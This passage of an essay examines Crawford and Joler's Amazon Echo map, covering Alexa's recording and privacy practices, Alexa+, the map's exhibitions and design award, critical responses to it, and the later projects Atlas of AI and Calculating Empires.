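Amazon employees also listened to recordings. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that workers in several countries were transcribing and labeling them, and Amazon confirmed this but said the sample was very small. The government alleged that access was much wider, with 30,000 employees able to open Alexa recordings over the 13 months up to September 2019, about half of whom had no business reason to.

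Amazon's own research also supports the claim that users train Alexa by reacting to its answers. In 2019 its researchers described a system that learned from customers who reworded a failed request. Whether this makes the customers workers depends on how you define work. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it does, and lists Amazon's use of live conversations to train Alexa among his examples of unrecognized labor.

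A separate case concerns voiceprints, which let Alexa tell one speaker from another. A federal judge has certified a class of Illinois residents who accuse Amazon of breaking the state's biometric privacy law (Levine, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*). As of October 7, 2026, the parties had not settled, and mediation was scheduled for October 29.

The essay's description of Amazon keeping users' voice commands no longer fits people who use the "Don't save recordings" setting, which deletes the audio once Alexa has processed it. Users have less control over what Amazon receives. Three Echo models used to offer an option to process commands on the device, according to The Washington Times (2025). Amazon withdrew it on March 28, 2025, and since then all recordings have gone to its data centers, as the company confirmed to Jackson (2025) in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*. Amazon moved the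 affected customers to "Don't save recordings".

### Alexa since 2018

In an email quoted in BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon*, Amazon said it made the 2025 change because of the needs of generative AI. It was introducing Alexa+, a new version of the assistant built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can write their own replies.

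The outer part of the 2018 diagram, from the speaker to the data center and back, is still accurate. The middle, where Alexa matches each request to an intent and hands it to a skill, is out of date. In Alexa+, language models interpret the request, choose which services to use and word the answer, so a person can ask for several things at once or change their mind halfway through. The map's training cluster also belongs to an earlier generation of the technology. The bottom of the map, which shows human knowledge as training data, describes Alexa+ better than it described the Alexa of 2018.

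Amazon seems to have lost money on the Echo, which is hard to square with the map's dollar signs and with Bezos's place at the top of the largest triangle. Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon* cites *The Wall Street Journal* for losses of 25 billion dollars in the years up to 2021. It presents Alexa+, which is free for Prime members and costs others 19.99 dollars a month, as the company's latest attempt to make money from the assistant. Miners' employers and component makers may well have profited from the speaker, but Bezos's fortune grew because investors valued the rest of the company.

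## Where was it shown, how was it received and what followed?

The map and its publication were first shown publicly at the Victoria and Albert Museum (V&A) in London, in "Artificially Intelligent," a display curated by Irini Papadimitriou that ran from September 6 to December 31, 2018. Crawford and Joler had adapted their website into a publication so that exhibitors could hand it out next to a large print of the map.

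### Museums and the design prize

The V&A acquired the PDF edition in 2019 for its Design, Architecture and Digital collection. It also took a copy of Crawford and Joler's website in a web archive format. The museum lists both authors as designers and values the work as an example of how graphic design can explore the infrastructure behind digital products, including its intangible parts. It also calls the work a record of corporate processes that outsiders cannot normally see.

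The Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York acquired the work in the same year. It lists an image file (catalogue number 161.2019.1) and a newsprint copy, both gifts from Crawford and Joler. MoMA also lists two 1969 issues of *The Black Panther*, the party newspaper that Emory Douglas designed, which likewise put political graphics on cheap paper that people could take home.

From May 2022 to November 2024, MoMA centered a gallery called "Systems" on the map. The other works were also designs about production networks and the people, materials and other living things they exploit. MoMA's *216*, an installation photograph from June 2022, shows the map with the Google Maps pin and *Workers Leaving the Googleplex*, Andrew Norman Wilson's video about the contractors who scanned books for Google. In the introductory text, the museum repeated one of the essay's weakest examples, telling visitors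 that miners extract "ancient lithium in Bolivia" to make a smartphone.

Other venues showed the work in between. ZKM, a media art center in Karlsruhe, showed it in early 2019, and the Ars Electronica festival in Linz included it later that year. BIO 26, the design biennial in Ljubljana, displayed the map as wallpaper, with the newspaper and a book beside it. LABoral, an art center in Gijón, Spain, included the work in an exhibition on technology, industry and society.

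The map also won the main annual award of London's Design Museum, whose *Beazley Designs of the Year 2019* lists it as the winner both overall and in the digital category. The museum announced the result at a ceremony on November 21, according to It's Nice That's *Map revealing the dark side of Amazon Echo* (2019). The 76 nominees included an electric bicycle, a mosque and the placards from the school climate strikes. In a separate vote, visitors chose a soft cover for crutches.

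Beatrice Galilee, who curated the exhibition of nominees, told CNN that devices that save us effort take "a spectacular amount of effort to generate", and that the project showed "the rest of the iceberg". Paul Thompson, who chaired the judges, thought that digital hardware might one day come with a list of ingredients, and that the map showed how this could look. That is generous, because a food label ranks ingredients by weight and the map gives no weights for anything in an Echo. Icon reported that another judge, Martino Gamper, praised the project's "honesty of materials applied to technology". He was borrowing an old principle of modern design, that an object should not disguise what it is made of.

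The previous year's prize had gone to Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs crimes and human rights abuses from images and other data. In both years, the judges chose an investigation over a product. According to Crawford's biography in *A Perspective on AI and Data in Design* (2023), the museum later included the map in "Design of the Decades", a look back at earlier winners. Because the map was included as a past winner, this adds less to its standing than the original award.

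### First responses

In September 2018, many news outlets were more interested in Amazon's patent for a worker cage than in the map. *The Techo-Human Stack* (2018), a Patheos blog post from September 12, instead discussed the project's argument and linked it to philosopher Albert Borgmann's "device paradigm."

Borgmann thought that a modern device supplies something people want while hiding the machinery that supplies it. In one of his examples, a wood stove needs somebody to cut logs and keep the fire going, and it draws a family into one room. Central heating provides the warmth without any of this, and most people in the house never think about the boiler. The Echo fits this description well. But Borgmann was mostly worried about the user, who loses skills and shared activities. Crawford and Joler are more concerned with the people whose work produces the device, such as miners and assembly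 workers, whom his stove example leaves out.

Academic writers have used the map in political arguments. Mollema, whose 2024 paper classed it as critical cartography, argues that decolonizing AI should mean "disenclosure", the philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for taking down the borders that colonial powers put up. Crawford and Joler's essay describes companies enclosing common knowledge, and Mollema goes further by asking what it would take to reverse the process.

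### Objections to the map's form and politics

*Ideologies of Awe & AI Art at the MoMA* (Cybernetic Forests, October 2023), an essay by a visitor, makes one of the best cases for the map. It compares the map with the artist Refik Anadol's *Unsupervised*, which was on a 24-foot screen one staircase below. Anadol trained an image generator on about 180,000 images from MoMA's archive, and the screen showed the shapes it produced as it moved from one artwork toward another. Data on weather and visitors' movements also affected the picture. A smaller display showed bits of code and data without explaining them, and an ambient drone played throughout.

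The essay's author found the piece beautiful but thought it taught visitors that AI is too complex to understand, so they can only sit and look. People nearby seemed to take it that way. The author thought Crawford and Joler did the opposite by showing what is inside machines that others present as too complex and powerful to engage with.

This is persuasive, but the map can produce awe too. It covers a wall with fine white lines and tiny labels, and few visitors will have time to read them all. When Ars Electronica showed the work, it warned in its introduction that the full extent of the process "can hardly be comprehended". Anadol's visitors came away with much the same idea. The essay's closing words, about a scale too complex to grasp, reinforce this impression. If people leave feeling that the system is too big, the map has worked against Crawford and Joler's hope that seeing the system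 would help people govern it.

Crawford and Joler could answer that the system's size is one of their findings, and that a neat diagram would hide it. A viewer of their map can also follow a voice command from the Echo to the data center and back, learning something at each step, while Anadol's screen has no such path. This reply is stronger for someone reading the publication than for a visitor looking at the wall.

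The map's treatment of workers is harder to defend. A miner appears as an income, a list of hazards and one corner of a triangle. Readers learn what mining does to miners but little about what miners want or how they have organized to get it. A campaigner might reasonably complain that this leaves action to readers, most of whom are higher on the income scale. Crawford and Joler present workers this way partly because they relied on published reports.

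In Crawford and Joler's defense, a map of a whole system has no room for many life stories, and its broad idea of labor has a political purpose. Fuchs and Sandoval defined digital labor broadly so that workers in very different jobs would see a common interest. Crawford and Joler adopt this definition but do little to pursue its aim.

The map's debt to Marx is also open to criticism. Every production triangle includes an owner who takes the profit, so a reader will find exploitation at every stage whatever the evidence. The map cannot show a loss like the one Amazon seems to have made on the Echo. It also fits poorly where people dig for themselves and sell to traders, as many small-scale miners in Congo do, because the trader may have most of the power without owning the mine.

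This objection applies mainly to the map's triangles, which rely most on Marx's theory and illustrate a view of capitalism more than they test it. The income column and the route of a voice command don't depend on Marx. A World Bank report would show just as wide a gap between the incomes of a Congolese miner and an American manager.

Museum display raises a different problem, because a gallery can turn an accusation into an attractive object, and the institutions involved have business ties of their own. An insurance company sponsored the Design Museum's prize. MoMA's web page for the "Systems" gallery mentions a 2018–19 project with Google that used machine learning to identify artworks in exhibition photographs. But neither museum seems to have softened the message. MoMA's gallery text refers openly to exploitation, and anyone can download the map and essay for free. Without the museums,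 far fewer people would have seen the map at full size, the only size at which it is easy to read.

### New Extractivism and Atlas of AI

Crawford and Joler's Echo essay describes "a new form of extractivism" that reaches into both the biosphere and people's inner lives, and ZKM used this passage to introduce the work. Joler took the phrase as the title of *New Extractivism* (2021), a video with animation by Živa Stanojević and Aleksandar Ilić and sound by Igor Lečić. As its title suggests, the video is about the essay's general idea, which the map had used to explain a single product.

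Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* came out in the same year. Its first three chapters, "Earth", "Labor" and "Data", follow the three kinds of extraction on the map. The later chapters cover classification, the reading of emotions from faces, and the state. The map shows everything from far above, but the book gets somewhat closer to its subject because Crawford visited places such as a lithium mine in Nevada and an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. In a review that Crawford quotes on her website, Karen Hao of *MIT Technology Review* singles out the book's "close-up, vivid descriptions of the earth and labor" behind AI.

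### Calculating Empires

Crawford and Joler's next large mapping project together was *Calculating Empires: A Genealogy of Technology and Power Since 1500*, which opened at Fondazione Prada's Osservatorio in Milan on November 23, 2023. In an Engelberg Center podcast episode a few days later, also titled *Calculating Empires*, Joler said the project had taken four years of intense research. It consists of two maps, each about 12 meters long and three meters high. One follows communication and computation, from the printing press to present-day chips. The other covers classification and control, including prisons, policing, education and the military.

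*Calculating Empires*, the leaflet for the Milan show, explains that the Echo map is about space and the new work is about time. Visitors saw the Echo map first, on the lower floor, and then went up to a dark room that Crawford and Joler compared to a literal black box. In the new work they return to enclosure, colonialism and hidden systems, but look for their origins in the past five centuries.

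The lower floor also filled some gaps in the 2018 work. *Calculating Empires*, a page from Crawford's research project Knowing Machines, describes a dissected Amazon Echo and a collection of the minerals that go into one. The mineral labels, however, mention lithium for batteries, mercury for laptop screens and gallium for DVDs. A plug-in speaker has none of these parts, so the collection was closer to one for electronics in general.

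Eight Amazon patents were displayed nearby, including ones on detecting emotion from a person's voice and on warehouses for drones. Knowing Machines treats them as a guide to Amazon's corporate vision, which is safer than taking them as evidence of what the company does. The cage patent appeared again in a paper relief that the artist Simon Denny had made in response to the Echo map.

Crawford and Joler's *Calculating Empires* (2023) has been shown in cities including Berlin, Tokyo and Paris. The project's website lists its awards, including the European Commission's 2024 grand prize for artistic exploration and a Silver Lion at the 2025 Venice architecture biennale. At exhibitions, Crawford and Joler put out two handmade books of the maps with pencils so that visitors can add notes and corrections. They write in the Milan leaflet that any such exhibition must be "incomplete, impartial, and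 subjective", presumably meaning "partial" rather than "impartial".

Its larger scope makes the choice of connections more important. AIthropology Lab's *Power, Drawn* (2026) points out that somebody had to choose the starting date, invent the categories and decide which events to join with a line, so a map like this one does more than reveal existing relationships. The same is true of the Echo map, but its readers can at least ask whether a mine or a cable has anything to do with the speaker. The newer map isn't limited to one object, and a link between a colonial archive and a modern database is much harder to check.

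MoMA has since acquired *Calculating Empires* and is showing it in *Full Disclosure: The Edge of Information Design*, which runs from September 27, 2026 to June 13, 2027. MoMA (2026) calls this its first exhibition entirely about information design. The 30 works, shown in a free street-level gallery, include Forensic Architecture's reconstruction of how Italy seized a migrant rescue ship. Paola Antonelli, who also organized the "Systems" gallery, leads the curators. She describes information designers as "reporters and translators" whose work leaves room for interpretation.

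The Echo map may not be on display at MoMA. The museum's announcement does not mention it, and the press images in *Full Disclosure* include only the later work. Their credit line lists Ryan Zurrer, an investor in cryptocurrency ventures, among the donors behind the acquisition. According to AIthropology Lab, cryptocurrencies and venture capital appear on the Echo map around the label "Financialization of everything", so his role is another reason to wonder what happens to criticism in a museum.
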